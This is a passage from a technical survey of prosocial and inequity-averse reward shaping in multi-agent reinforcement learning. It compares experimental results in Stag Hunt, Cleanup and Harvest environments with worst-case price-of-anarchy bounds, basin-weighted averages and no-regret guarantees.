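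Peysakhovich and Lerer trained pairs of agents on this matrix game from random starting policies and varied *g*. They compared pairs with zero, one, and two prosocial agents (α = 1). Pairs hunted less as the penalty for hunting alone grew. Prosocial rewards made them hunt more but did not guarantee it, and one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two. A designer who controls only one agent could therefore raise that agent's own long-run payoff by also rewarding it for its partner's payoff.

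This advantage of a single prosocial agent doesn't carry over to all larger groups. In one set of experiments, five agents were connected in a network, and each chose one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four outer agents are linked only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group hunted. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little influence. The difference makes sense because each outer agent in a star has only the central agent as a partner, while each agent in a fully connected network has four partners.

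Agents had even more trouble with the weak-link game, in which five players each choose an effort *e* from 0 to 5 and receive *A* times the lowest effort in the group, minus their own effort. If *A* is above 1, any common effort level is an equilibrium, and the best one has everyone choosing 5. Over 100 replicates, groups coordinated poorly on the best equilibrium even when all five agents were prosocial and *A* was high.

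A simplified version with two neighbouring effort levels suggests why. Suppose that each of the other four players independently picks the higher level with probability *q*. An extra unit of effort costs a player 1, and it helps the group only if all four others have made it too, which happens with probability $q^4$. In that case each of the five players gains *A*. The extra effort is worthwhile when

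$$A\,(1+4\alpha)\,q^{4} \;\ge\; 1.$$

With *A* = 2, a selfish player needs *q* to be at least 0.84. A prosocial player needs at least 0.74 at the experiment's probable α of 1/6, and at least 0.56 even at α = 1. It still has to count on four other players at once, and caring about them doesn't make them more reliable.

### Stag Hunts with movement and time

The same experimenters then built games in which agents have to discover hunting through long sequences of moves. In three of these games, two agents walk around a five-by-five grid.

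- In Markov Stag Hunt, plants are worth 1 point and a stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it together. An agent that steps on it alone loses *g* points. The stag moves towards the nearest agent.
- In Harvest, an agent can pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matures, when picking it gives 2 points to both agents. Waiting is risky because the partner may pick the plant early.
- In Escalation, both agents score a point each time they step together onto a lit square. When one breaks the streak, the other pays a penalty proportional to its length.

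The fourth game, Escalation Pong, has the same structure, but agents play it from the raw pixels of the Atari game. Both agents score when either returns the ball, and an agent that misses penalizes the other. Training ran for 200,000 episodes in the first two games, 500,000 in Escalation and 380,000 in Escalation Pong.

Prosocial rewards helped pairs coordinate in all four games, but by very different amounts. In the two Escalation games, payoffs changed smoothly with risk and prosociality, because agents can settle on a streak of any length. Prosocial rewards helped least in Markov Stag Hunt and in Harvest at very high risk. Making only one agent prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt.

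Peysakhovich and Lerer attribute that last contrast to what agents encounter while they still move at random. In Harvest, a random walker often picks up mature plants by accident, and once one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag chases the nearest agent, which usually meets it alone and is punished before it has seen a joint hunt. Even a prosocial agent then learns to avoid the stag. In a variant where the stag runs away, agents never learned to hunt because random movement rarely brought both to the stag at the same time.

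Every one of these games had a good equilibrium, and a prosocial reward made it more attractive once agents had found it. But agents can't learn from such a reward about an outcome they hardly ever experience. The payoffs they get while half-trained also affect which outcome they end up learning, although these payoffs don't affect which outcomes are equilibria.

### What prosocial rewards cost

Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge three drawbacks, one of which is that prosocial agents can be exploited. Suppose that in a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 and mutual defection gives each 2, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight α above 0.5 cooperates whatever the partner does. Against a selfish partner, this raises the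 pair's total from 4 to 5 but cuts the prosocial agent's payoff from 2 to 1.

Prosocial rewards can also make learning noisier. Suppose seven agents' rewards vary independently and have equal variance, and an agent's actions affect only its own reward. At α = 1, the agent learns from the sum of all seven rewards, which has seven times the variance of its own, so it needs about seven times as many samples to measure the effect of an action equally well. Real environments fall between this case and one where every action affects everybody, but the problem grows with the size of the group.

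A prosocial agent can still do worse than a selfish one when its partner doesn't adapt. In the example above, an agent that hunts beside a partner who always forages loses 5 points a round.

### Turning a dilemma into something else

In a Stag Hunt, joint cooperation is already an equilibrium for selfish agents, so a prosocial reward only has to steer them towards it. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, joint cooperation isn't an equilibrium for selfish agents, so the reward has to make it one. With the payoffs above, this requires α to be at least 0.5, and when α is above 0.5, joint defection is no longer an equilibrium.

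Other reward formulas can make joint cooperation an equilibrium while leaving joint defection as one too. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent the logarithm of its own payoff plus α times the sum of the others' logarithms. Logarithms make a gain to a poor agent count for more than the same gain to a rich one. For these payoffs, the paper's formula puts the α at which joint cooperation becomes an equilibrium at log(4/3)/log(3), or about 0.26. By the same calculation, joint defection remains an equilibrium up to α = 1. Between those two weights, the agents face a Stag Hunt, and the reward formula alone doesn't determine whether they will learn to cooperate.

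### Early experiments on inequity aversion

Most experiments on social dilemmas use two environments that DeepMind developed in the late 2010s. In Cleanup, agents eat apples in an orchard, but apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clean a river, which earns it no reward. In DeepMind's Harvest, a different game from the Harvest described above, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In both environments, an agent can fire a beam that makes it lose 1 point and takes 50 points from its target.

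Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, penalised agents for unequal rewards. With $r_i$ as agent *i*'s own reward and *N* agents, the formula is

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{k_{\text{behind}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j-r_i,0) - \frac{k_{\text{ahead}}}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i-r_j,0).$$

Because rewards arrive at different times, the penalties compare running totals of recent rewards. The strongest results came with $k_{\text{behind}}$ = 5 and $k_{\text{ahead}}$ = 0.05.

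This formula is only partly prosocial. Applied to single rewards in a group of five, it gives an α of about 0.013 to an agent ahead of everyone and about −0.21 to an agent behind everyone. The agent behind gains when others lose, so it has a reason to fine them.

The baseline group of five selfish learners failed in both environments. In Cleanup, when agents were averse to being ahead, two of the five regularly cleaned, and the group collected many more apples. Aversion to being behind didn't help there. In Harvest, aversion to being ahead brought a small gain, while aversion to being behind brought a large one, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined the others for overeating, which preserved the apples but destroyed a great deal of the group's reward.

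Hughes and colleagues also delayed the inequity penalty, and its benefit disappeared. This suggests that much of the gain came from timing. An agent that depletes a patch suffers from the loss only much later, and learning algorithms are bad at linking the loss to the action that caused it, whereas the undelayed inequity penalty arrives immediately. The theorems on altruistic equilibria don't capture this benefit, because they assume players who already know the consequences of each choice.

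In the same experiments, agents averse to being ahead needed most of the group to share that aversion, and Hughes and colleagues describe them as quite exploitable. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, however, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) trained agents with different degrees of concern for others in two mixed-motive games. Agents from these varied populations learned policies that performed well and generalised better than those of agents from uniform populations.

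### Full altruism and the division of labour

Two later studies trained agents at exactly α = 1. In both, the agents split into workers and eaters.

Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Cleanup with ten seeds per method, and made the task harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. Selfish pairs earned a total of about 120 points per 1,000-step episode. Fully altruistic pairs, which learned from the average of both rewards (α = 1), earned about 180, but in all ten altruistic runs one agent did all the cleaning. The paper went online in July 2026 under a 2022 conference header, so the experiments may be several years old.

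Their own method combines altruism with a preference for equality:

$$u = \left(w\,R_{\text{own}}^{\rho} + (1-w)\,R_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

*R* is an agent's discounted future reward, and *w* is the weight it gives its own reward. At ρ = 1 the formula is a plain weighted sum, and lower values of ρ favour equality. In Cleanup, *w* = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2. When both agents expect the same reward, *w* = 0.3 corresponds to an α of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so each agent gives more weight to the other's reward than to its own. The fairness term changes α when their expected rewards differ. If the other agent expects twice as much, α falls to about 1.3, and if it expects half as much, α rises to about 4.

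With this reward, pairs earned about 310 points, and both agents cleaned in nine runs out of ten. The standard deviations of the totals across seeds were 60 points for this method, 20 for the fully altruistic pairs and 30 for the selfish ones, so the ranking is fairly secure for two agents. When the weight on the agent's own reward became very small, however, equality fell sharply and one agent again did most of the work. In Harvest, agents trained with the combined reward earned 720 points, compared with 580 for α = 1 and 490 for selfish agents. That comparison used a single seed, so it is unclear whether the differences would hold up in another run.

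Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Cleanup and found a more severe split. When all seven maximised the plain sum of rewards, only two learned to harvest, and the group ate about 40 apples per episode. When they maximised the sum of logarithms instead, the group ate about 120, and all seven got similar shares. Both groups were fully altruistic (α = 1), so this comparison measures the effect of fairness but doesn't show whether altruistic agents did better or worse than selfish ones.

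A second experiment kept the logarithms and varied α. Groups with α = 0.7 collected the most apples, and those with α = 1 collected the fewest. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the noise problem, since a fully altruistic agent is rewarded when other agents eat apples, whatever it is doing at the time. Their curves show averages and ranges within a rolling window of runs, which makes it hard to judge how much the ranking would change with the seed. They also trained the agents for only 300,000 steps, so the altruistic ones may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck.

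### Higher totals with a poorer poorest agent

The most carefully controlled of these studies points that way. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained for 5 million steps in Clean Up (the same game as Cleanup) and Commons Harvest (a version of the DeepMind Harvest). They tuned every method on three seeds and then measured it on eight new ones. Their prosocial agents received

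$$u_i^t = r_i^t + b\,\bar{e}_{-i}^{\,t},$$

where $\bar{e}_{-i}^{\,t}$ is the average, over the other agents, of a fading sum of recent rewards. A single apple therefore counts over many steps, and the weight *b* doesn't convert directly to α.

In the third environment, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever at the same moment so that the others can leave through a door. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1 and each that leaves gains 10, so the best possible total is 20 − 3 = 17.

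| Environment | Reward | Group total | Poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape Room, 5 agents | Selfish | −0.3 | −0.25 |
| | Prosocial | 17 | −1 |
| | Inequity-averse | 17 | −1 |
| Clean Up, 5 agents | Selfish | 248 | 5 |
| | Prosocial | 1,530 | 0 |
| | Inequity-averse | 964 | 96 |
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | Selfish | 211 | 28 |
| | Prosocial | 657 | 0.6 |
| | Inequity-averse | −1,935 | −771 |

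Prosocial rewards raised the group total in all three environments, sixfold in Clean Up and threefold in Commons Harvest. The 95% confidence intervals for prosocial and selfish agents are far apart. In Escape Room, all eight prosocial groups reached the optimum, even though nobody pulling the lever is also an equilibrium at any α. An agent who pulls it alone loses a point without opening anything.

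With prosocial rewards, the poorest agent ended up worse off than under selfish learning in every environment. In Clean Up, the two poorest prosocial agents did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them ate nothing for the whole run. In Commons Harvest, one agent took about 560 of the group's 657 points. Social cost and social welfare don't measure how a group divides its results, so neither the bounds nor the usual learning curves would show the poorest agent's loss.

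Some of the apparent benefit may also come simply from making rewards larger. When Mohamed and colleagues enlarged only each agent's own reward as a control, the total in Commons Harvest rose from 211 to 302, a fifth of the gain from the prosocial reward. Studies without such a control can't separate the effect of the social term from that of a larger learning signal.

The study mainly aimed to test whether agents could do without direct access to each other's rewards, which deployed systems from different makers may not share. Each agent learned to predict its own reward, then used that predictor to estimate others' rewards from what it saw them do. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used these predictions and an estimate of each agent's future rewards earned 1,353 in total. The poorest agent earned 252, because all five shared the cleaning and the apples almost evenly. But when agents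 could see only a small window of the map, those using the same method earned nothing. Under that restriction, the plain prosocial agents, which still received the others' true rewards, collected about 1,900 apples, but the poorest again earned nothing.

Agents could also learn to take turns. In Escape Room, Mohamed and colleagues gave some agents a running record of who had earned what in earlier episodes and discounted the gains of those who were ahead. With five agents, every member of the group earned a positive amount on average, but the total fell from 17 to about 13. The agents shared the lever but had no way to agree on whose turn it was, so too few or too many often pulled it at once.

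Group size produced the clearest failure. With nine agents in Commons Harvest, the average total fell to −2,268 for prosocial groups and −12,818 for inequity-averse groups, although the experimenters had tuned the weights separately for that size. Only fines can push a total so far below zero, so these agents must have been firing at each other heavily. All but one of the methods with a social term collapsed in this setting, while the selfish learners did not. A prosocial reward that triples the total for seven agents in Commons Harvest can thus be far worse than selfishness for nine. Willis and colleagues also saw large differences between seeds in this environment.

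## Why the worst equilibrium and the average outcome can move apart

The price of anarchy doesn't depend on how often learning ends at each equilibrium, so it can leave out much of what a prosocial reward does. In the Stag Hunt, the reward makes learners reach a bad equilibrium less often without removing it. In the six-resource congestion game, the reward can add a bad equilibrium that learners seldom reach.

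### Both measurements on the Stag Hunt

In a Stag Hunt where joint hunting pays 2 each, foraging pays 1 and hunting alone pays −4, joint foraging is an equilibrium even for players with α = 1. If one of two foragers switches to hunting, the total reward falls from 2 to −3, so neither switches. Joint hunting yields a total of 4, so the ratio of the best total to the total in the worst pure equilibrium is 4/2 = 2 at both α = 0 and α = 1.

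The average uses the same uniformly random starting beliefs as before, with thresholds of 5/6 for selfish agents and 5/12 for altruistic agents at α = 1. Both agents start above the threshold, and so are certain to hunt, with probability (1/6)² = 1/36 for selfish pairs and (7/12)² = 49/144 for altruistic pairs. Undecided pairs make up another 10/36 of selfish starts and 70/144 of altruistic starts. Counting them all as foragers gives the lowest possible hunting share, and counting them all as hunters gives the highest.

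| | Share of pairs that end up hunting | Mean total reward | Optimum divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | 2.8% to 30.6% | 2.06 to 2.61 | 1.95 to 1.53 |
| α = 1 | 34.0% to 82.6% | 2.68 to 3.65 | 1.49 to 1.10 |

Altruistic pairs do better on average than selfish pairs, even if every undecided altruistic pair forages and every undecided selfish pair hunts, provided that each pair settles on one of the two pure equilibria.

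If agents learn by gradient ascent, the share of starting points that lead to hunting can be calculated exactly. Each agent changes its probability of hunting, *x* or *y*, at a speed proportional to hunting's current advantage. If *p*\* is the threshold, the combined gap (*x* − *p*\*) + (*y* − *p*\*) grows at a rate proportional to itself. It therefore never changes sign, and a pair ends up hunting exactly when *x* + *y* starts above 2*p*\*. For selfish agents the sum must exceed 5/3, which leaves a triangle of starting points with area (1/3)²/2 = 1/18, or 5.6%. At α = 1 it must exceed 5/6, and the hunting share is 1 − (5/6)²/2 = 47/72, or 65%. The optimum divided by the mean reward falls from 1.89 for selfish agents to 1.21 at α = 1.

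These figures depend heavily on the starting points. If both agents begin by hunting half the time, selfish pairs always end up foraging and pairs with α = 1 always end up hunting, so the average ratio falls from 2 to 1. If both begin by hunting 90% of the time, they end up hunting at either weight, so the prosocial reward doesn't affect the outcome.

The ratio of 2 also leaves out an equilibrium. When each player hunts with a probability of exactly *p*\*, both are indifferent between their actions, so this is a mixed equilibrium, one in which players randomise. For selfish players its expected total is 2, the same as for joint foraging. At α = 1 each player hunts with probability 5/12, and the expected total is

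$$\frac{25}{144}\cdot 4 + \frac{70}{144}\cdot(-3) + \frac{49}{144}\cdot 2 = -\frac{1}{12}.$$

If mixed equilibria count, altruism makes the worst equilibrium of this Stag Hunt considerably worse, and the price of anarchy stops being meaningful because its denominator is negative. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave mixed equilibria out of their analysis because such equilibria are extremely unstable. The gradient calculation supports that choice, since only starting points with *x* + *y* exactly equal to 2*p*\* lead to the mixed equilibrium, and those points form a line with no area.

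### Both measurements on the six-resource game

In the six-resource game, three selfish players always end up on the short routes, at a cost of 7.5. Fully altruistic players can also get stuck on the long routes, at a cost of 21, so the ratio of the worst pure equilibrium's cost to the optimal cost rises from 1 to 2.8.

To get an average, we can have each player choose its first route by flipping a fair coin. Then, on each turn, a randomly chosen player moves to the route it prefers, given where the others are. At α = 1, a player prefers the route with the lower social cost.

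| Players on the long route | Social cost | Chance at the start | Chance of ending with all on the long route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 3/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 21.5 | 3/8 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 21 | 1/8 | 1 |

With one player on the long route, only that player wants to move, and its return brings the group to the optimum. With two, all three players want to move. If the turn falls to the player on the short route, which happens a third of the time, it joins the others and the group is stuck. If it falls to either of the other two, that player returns, and the last one follows later. The chance of ending in the bad equilibrium is therefore

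$$\frac18 + \frac38\cdot\frac13 = \frac14,$$

and the average cost is ¾ × 7.5 + ¼ × 21 = 10.875, or 1.45 times the optimum. The same calculation holds for every α above 0.5, because the players' preferences between routes don't change in that range. Altruism worsens both measurements in this game, but it worsens the average much less than the worst case.

The average falls almost to the optimum if players adjust probabilities gradually instead of jumping between routes. Suppose the other two players take the long route with probabilities *x* and *y*. A player's own move from the short route to the long one then changes the expected social cost by

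$$9.5 - 5(x+y).$$

This matches the table, since the change is +9.5 when both others take the short route, +4.5 when one does, and −0.5 when neither does. At α = 1, the long route is attractive only if *x* + *y* exceeds 1.9. If no pair of players starts with a sum above 1.9, all three move towards the short route, which makes the long one even less attractive. If starting probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a given pair's sum exceeds 1.9 with probability 0.1²/2 = 0.005. With three pairs, at most 1.5% of starts can lead to the bad equilibrium, so the average ratio is at most 1 + 0.015 × 1.8, or about 1.03.

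The same game, with the same altruism weight and equilibria, has an average ratio of 1.45 under one learning process and below 1.03 under another. The gap arises because, when every player has α = 1, they all adjust their probabilities to reduce the expected social cost, so gradual learning never raises it. Players can then reach the arrangement with a social cost of 21 only from a start whose expected social cost is at least 21, and the average for starts is 18.

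### Weighting each equilibrium by its basin

Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, turned this kind of calculation into a general measure. Their average price of anarchy weights each equilibrium by the share of starting points that lead to it:

$$\mathrm{APoA} = \frac{1}{C(s^*)}\sum_{e} \mathrm{vol}(B_e)\, C(e),$$

where $B_e$ is the basin of attraction of equilibrium *e* and vol($B_e$) is its share of all possible starting strategies. (The sum becomes an integral if there is a continuum of equilibria.) As long as learning always settles at an equilibrium, the result lies between the price of stability and the price of anarchy.

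Panageas and Piliouras study the replicator dynamic, a learning rule from evolutionary biology. Each player changes the probability of an action at a rate equal to that probability times the action's advantage over the player's average payoff. They prove that in linear congestion games, and in networks of two-player games where both players always receive equal payoffs, each starting point leads to a single resting point. They also prove that the starting points leading to unstable resting points have zero total volume, so unstable equilibria contribute nothing to the average outcome.

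Their Stag Hunt pays 5 each for joint hunting, 0 for hunting alone, 4 for foraging beside a hunter and 2 for joint foraging. Selfish players hunt when *p* is above 2/3. By finding a quantity that stays constant along each path of learning, Panageas and Piliouras calculated that 26.36% of starts lead to hunting and 73.64% to foraging. For a symmetric Stag Hunt with threshold *p*\*, the same constant gives the foraging share as

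$$\int_0^1\left(\frac{1-t^{w}}{1-t^{\,w+1}}\right)^2 dt, \qquad w=\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}.$$

With *w* = 2 this reproduces their 73.64%. In the game with a payoff of −4 for hunting alone, *w* is 5 for selfish players and 5/7 at α = 1, so the hunting share rises from 7.8% to 62%. Gradient ascent gave 5.6% and 65% respectively, so the choice between it and the replicator matters little in this Stag Hunt. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) places both rules in one family with a parameter *q*, which is 0 for gradient ascent and 1 for a version of the replicator.

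The gap is even wider in the game of Panageas and Piliouras when the players are altruistic. At α = 1, joint hunting is worth 10 and every other outcome is worth 4. Joint foraging is still an equilibrium, since a player who switches alone leaves the total at 4, so the price of anarchy stays at 10/4 = 2.5. The average ratio, however, falls from 1.79 to 1. Hunting is the better choice if the partner has any chance of hunting, so every start in which both players hunt with positive probability leads to joint hunting.

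Panageas and Piliouras studied only selfish players, and most of their averages are reassuring. In their two-player coordination games, each player earns 1 if they match on one action and *w* if they match on the other. The price of anarchy grows without limit as *w* rises, but the average never exceeds 1.21. When a central player coordinates with any number of outer players, the average stays below 1.42.

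These figures don't apply to Stag Hunts. For selfish players, the Stag Hunt above has the same learning paths as the coordination game with *w* = 2. But the larger basin (73.64%) belongs to the better equilibrium in the coordination game and to the worse one in the Stag Hunt, so the average ratio is 1.15 in the coordination game and 1.79 in the Stag Hunt.

### One-resource games

In the game where *m* players choose among *m* identical resources, choosing at random is another equilibrium that doesn't affect the average. Panageas and Piliouras show that the average ratio for selfish players is 1. They measure cost by the most crowded resource instead of the sum, but this doesn't change the result here, because both are lowest when each player has a resource to itself.

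Their result extends to altruists in this game. If *x* others use a resource, joining it costs a player *x* + 1 and adds *x* to the others' costs, so an altruist counts a cost of 1 + (1+α)*x*. The difference an altruist sees between two resources is therefore 1 + α times the difference a selfish player sees. Altruists follow the same learning paths as selfish players, only faster, and end up on separate resources from almost every starting point. For every α, the worst ratio, counting mixed equilibria, stays near 2 for large *m*, and the average ratio stays at 1.

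Altruism can improve the average outcome when resources are unequal. In the earlier two-driver example, a selfish driver prefers the congestible road to the constant one whenever there is any chance that the other driver is elsewhere. Gradual learning therefore puts both drivers on the congestible road, where their total travel time is 4/3 of the optimum. Almost every starting point leads to this equilibrium, even though each driver is indifferent between the roads once there. With any α above 0, a driver prefers the constant road when the other is likely enough to take the congestible one, so the two end up on different roads. This lowers both the worst pure-equilibrium ratio and the average ratio from 4/3 to 1.

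### What the average assumes

The replicator theorem is stated without altruism, but one can extend it to other congestion games. Milchtaich shows that altruistic players in a congestion game have the same potential as selfish players in a game with altered delays. For a delay of *ax* + *b*, the altered delay is (1+α)*ax* + *b* − α*a*, which is also linear. The constant *b* − α*a* can be negative. Panageas and Piliouras exclude negative constants in their definition of the game, but their convergence proof doesn't use the constant's sign.

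Learning must also converge. Panageas and Piliouras cite games in which the replicator dynamic cycles forever and does better than even the best equilibrium, so the price of stability and the price of anarchy no longer bound the average outcome. The assumption of uniformly random starting points reflects ignorance about the agents, so an engineer who knows how a system initialises its policies should use that distribution instead, as the Stag Hunt with 50% and 90% starting points illustrates.

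Later work suggests that learning doesn't reliably find the best of many equilibria. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) studies two players who start from a uniformly random pair of actions in a game with a randomly drawn potential and take turns making their best reply. As the games grow, the rank of the equilibrium they reach, suitably rescaled, spreads over a continuous range instead of concentrating at the top. When both players are fully altruistic (α = 1), ranking by potential is the same as ranking by social cost, so even players who both aim to minimize social cost often stop at an equilibrium well below the best in large random games of this kind.

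The learning algorithm's settings can also change the size of a basin. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) studies selfish agents that learn the value of each action from experience in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Within a range of discount factors (the weight on future rewards), the basin of one equilibrium covers between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting configurations. For some payoffs, lowering the learning rate below 1 enlarges that basin when agents give future rewards enough weight and explore little. Two laboratories could train agents with identical rewards in the same game but get different average outcomes if they chose different learning rates.

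### Does more altruism help at stable equilibria?

Altruism might be safe if it could do harm only at unstable equilibria, since learning tends to avoid them. Milchtaich proves results that partly establish that the harm is limited to these equilibria.

By his definition, an arrangement of strategies is stable if players who switch from it one at a time to a nearby alternative lose on average, across all players and all orders of switching. The definition doesn't refer to any learning rule. In a potential game with costs, a stable arrangement is a strict local minimum of the potential.

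One of his theorems follows a single equilibrium as α rises. If the strategies change smoothly with α and the equilibrium is stable throughout, social welfare rises; if it is "definitely unstable" throughout, meaning that the switchers gain on average, welfare falls. For equilibria in which no player's strategy is at the edge of its range, he also gives the rate of change:

$$\frac{dW}{d\alpha} = -(1-\alpha)\; v^{\mathsf T} H\, v.$$

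Here *W* is social welfare, *v* lists how fast each player's strategy changes with α, and the matrix *H* describes how each player's incentive to change its strategy depends on every player's strategy. If *H* is negative definite, $v^{\mathsf T} H v$ is negative for every non-zero *v*, so welfare increases.

The mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt with a payoff of −4 shows the opposite case. Each player hunts with probability 5/(6+6α), which falls at the rate 5/(6(1+α)²). One player's incentive to hunt rises by 6(1+α) for each unit of the other's hunting probability, so *H* has this number in its two off-diagonal places and zeros elsewhere. The formula then gives

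$$\frac{dW}{d\alpha} = -\frac{25\,(1-\alpha)}{3\,(1+\alpha)^3}.$$

As α rises from 0 to 1, the expected total falls by 25/12, from 2 to −1/12, as before. Altruism does harm at this equilibrium, but learners move away from it after a slight disturbance.

The six-resource game shows that stability alone doesn't guarantee a low social cost. At α = 1 the all-long arrangement is stable because it is a strict local minimum of the social cost, but that cost is still 2.8 times the optimum. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns an equilibrium that changes smoothly with α. The all-long arrangement stays fixed and becomes an equilibrium when α reaches 0.5.

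Another of Milchtaich's theorems applies to unrelated equilibria at two altruism weights. Welfare is at least as high at the larger weight if both equilibria are globally stable in a weak sense, meaning that players who switch to any other arrangement, near or far, don't gain on average. In a potential game with costs, the arrangement with the lowest potential always meets this condition. The all-long arrangement fails it, since its cost of 21 is far above the optimum of 7.5. Learners that adjust gradually can settle at any local minimum, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their welfare will be at least as high at the larger weight.

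In the worst-case games behind the congestion bound, suppose the H resources have a delay of 1 + α times their number of users. A player with weight α is then indifferent between the two routes if both others are certain to take the long one, and prefers the short one if there is any doubt. Learners that start near the bad equilibrium will therefore move away from it at every α. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* proves the selfish case, as the opening section explained.

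A small change to the delays makes these bad equilibria strict, and learners that start close enough to a strict equilibrium converge to it. If the delay on each H resource is 0.9 times its number of users instead of 1 times, selfish players strictly prefer to stay on the long routes, and the ratio falls only from 2.5 to 2.42. At α = 1, lowering the factor from 2 to 1.5 gives the six-resource game above, which has a strict equilibrium with a ratio of 2.8 instead of 3. Both selfish and altruistic players can therefore have bad equilibria close to the bound that attract learners, though the starting points that lead to them may be only a small set.

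The worst case and the average can't differ if a game has only one equilibrium and learning converges to it. Games in which players can split their traffic are the clearest example. Milchtaich extends his result for linear delays to some nonlinear ones, including delays that grow with the cube of the traffic. With these delays, a game has at most one equilibrium in which every player uses all of its available routes, and that equilibrium is stable if it exists.

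### When a worst-case bound also limits learning

The two measurements are linked for no-regret learners because smoothness bounds also limit their long-run average cost, as Chen and colleagues prove. A player's regret after *T* rounds is the difference between the cost it incurred and the cost it would have incurred with the best single strategy in hindsight, if the others had played the same way. Under no-regret learning, the average regret per round shrinks to zero. For an altruistic player, both costs include the weighted costs of the others.

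Their proof also covers learners whose regret hasn't vanished. If the players' average regrets add up to *R*, the average social cost satisfies

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s^t) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\,C(s^*) + \frac{R}{1-\mu}.$$

In linear congestion games, a unit of total regret can therefore add 1.5 to the bound for selfish players (μ = 1/3) but only 1 for fully altruistic ones (μ = 0). An altruist's regret includes everyone's costs, though, and may be larger, so the lower figure isn't a clear advantage for altruism.

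The replicator dynamic meets the no-regret condition in some congestion games. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (2014) turns the dynamic into a discrete-time algorithm and proves that its discounted regret vanishes if the step sizes are at most 1/2 and the sum of their squares becomes negligible relative to their sum. In such cases, an average over basins of attraction and a smoothness bound apply to the same learners.

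The bound limits how high the average cost can be, but it doesn't determine how far below that limit the average falls. Three players with α = 1 who stay on the long routes of the six-resource game forever have no regret, because each would raise the social cost by switching back alone. Their average cost of 21 is within the limit of 3 × 7.5 = 22.5. No-regret learners could also spend almost all their time at the optimum.

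In the Stag Hunt, altruism weakens what the no-regret condition guarantees, even though it improves the outcomes of gradient and replicator learning. A selfish player can secure a reward of 1 per round by always foraging, so two selfish no-regret learners must average a total of at least 2 in the long run. With α = 1, foraging no longer secures the player's objective, because the partner may be penalized for hunting alone. Two altruists who play the mixed equilibrium forever have no regret, but their average total is −1/12. Increasing the penalty for hunting alone lowers this total without limit, so no finite bound covers all Stag Hunts with α = 1.

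### Whether trained agents are no-regret learners

Direct measurements of regret in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning seem to be lacking. Proofs of low regret exist for algorithms designed to achieve it. For example, *Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (2024) constructs such an algorithm for potential games in which players see only the results of their own choices, and extends it to games with changing states. The agents in the experiments on prosocial rewards use general-purpose methods. Peysakhovich and Lerer train theirs with a standard optimiser at a learning rate of 0.01, and treat the other agents as part of the environment.

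Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment behaves the same way throughout training, but Peysakhovich and Lerer note that here the other agents keep changing. A no-regret guarantee has to hold whatever those agents do. Peysakhovich and Lerer instead rely on a weaker link to equilibrium: if independent learners converge to deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. This holds only if each agent has found its best reply, which is easy with two actions but much harder with a neural network and thousands of possible sequences of moves.

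The agents in the nine-agent prosocial groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained in Commons Harvest fined each other heavily, which indirectly suggests that trained agents can have high regret. If a fine takes a little reward from the agent that imposes it and a lot from its target, as in the original Harvest, an agent with a positive weight on others' rewards is worse off from both losses. With the other agents' actions held fixed, it would have done better by its own objective if it had never fined anyone, unless the fines saved enough apples to make up for those losses. Agents that kept fining until the end of training would therefore not have had vanishing regret. This inference is weaker than a measurement, which an experimenter could make by replaying the other agents' recorded behaviour and training a fresh agent against it to see how much reward the original one missed.

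Even if the agents in these experiments had low regret, someone would have to find values of λ and μ for each environment before the theorems applied. The bounds described so far cover congestion, cost-sharing and valid utility games, not Cleanup or Commons Harvest. A no-regret bound also limits the average over all of training, while experimenters usually report the final stretch. Peysakhovich and Lerer averaged only the last rounds of their matrix games. A group of agents could keep its average over training within the bound and still behave badly at the end, just before deployment.

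## Whole classes of games against chosen test environments

The theorems and the experiments have few games in common. A bound comes from the worst game in a class, while experimenters pick a few environments, often ones where selfish agents do badly. Both choices affect how useful altruism appears.

A wider class can't have a lower price of anarchy than a narrower one inside it, because it contains every game in the narrower class, including the bad ones. The choice of class can even reverse the effect of altruism. The bound for linear congestion games rises with α, but it falls with α when the class is restricted to games where every player picks one resource from the same set. Experimenters who study cooperation, by contrast, tend to choose test environments that favour altruism. If selfish agents already reach the best outcome in an environment, a prosocial reward can only leave the result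 unchanged or make it worse, so these experimenters have little reason to include it.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma on which both kinds of evidence agree

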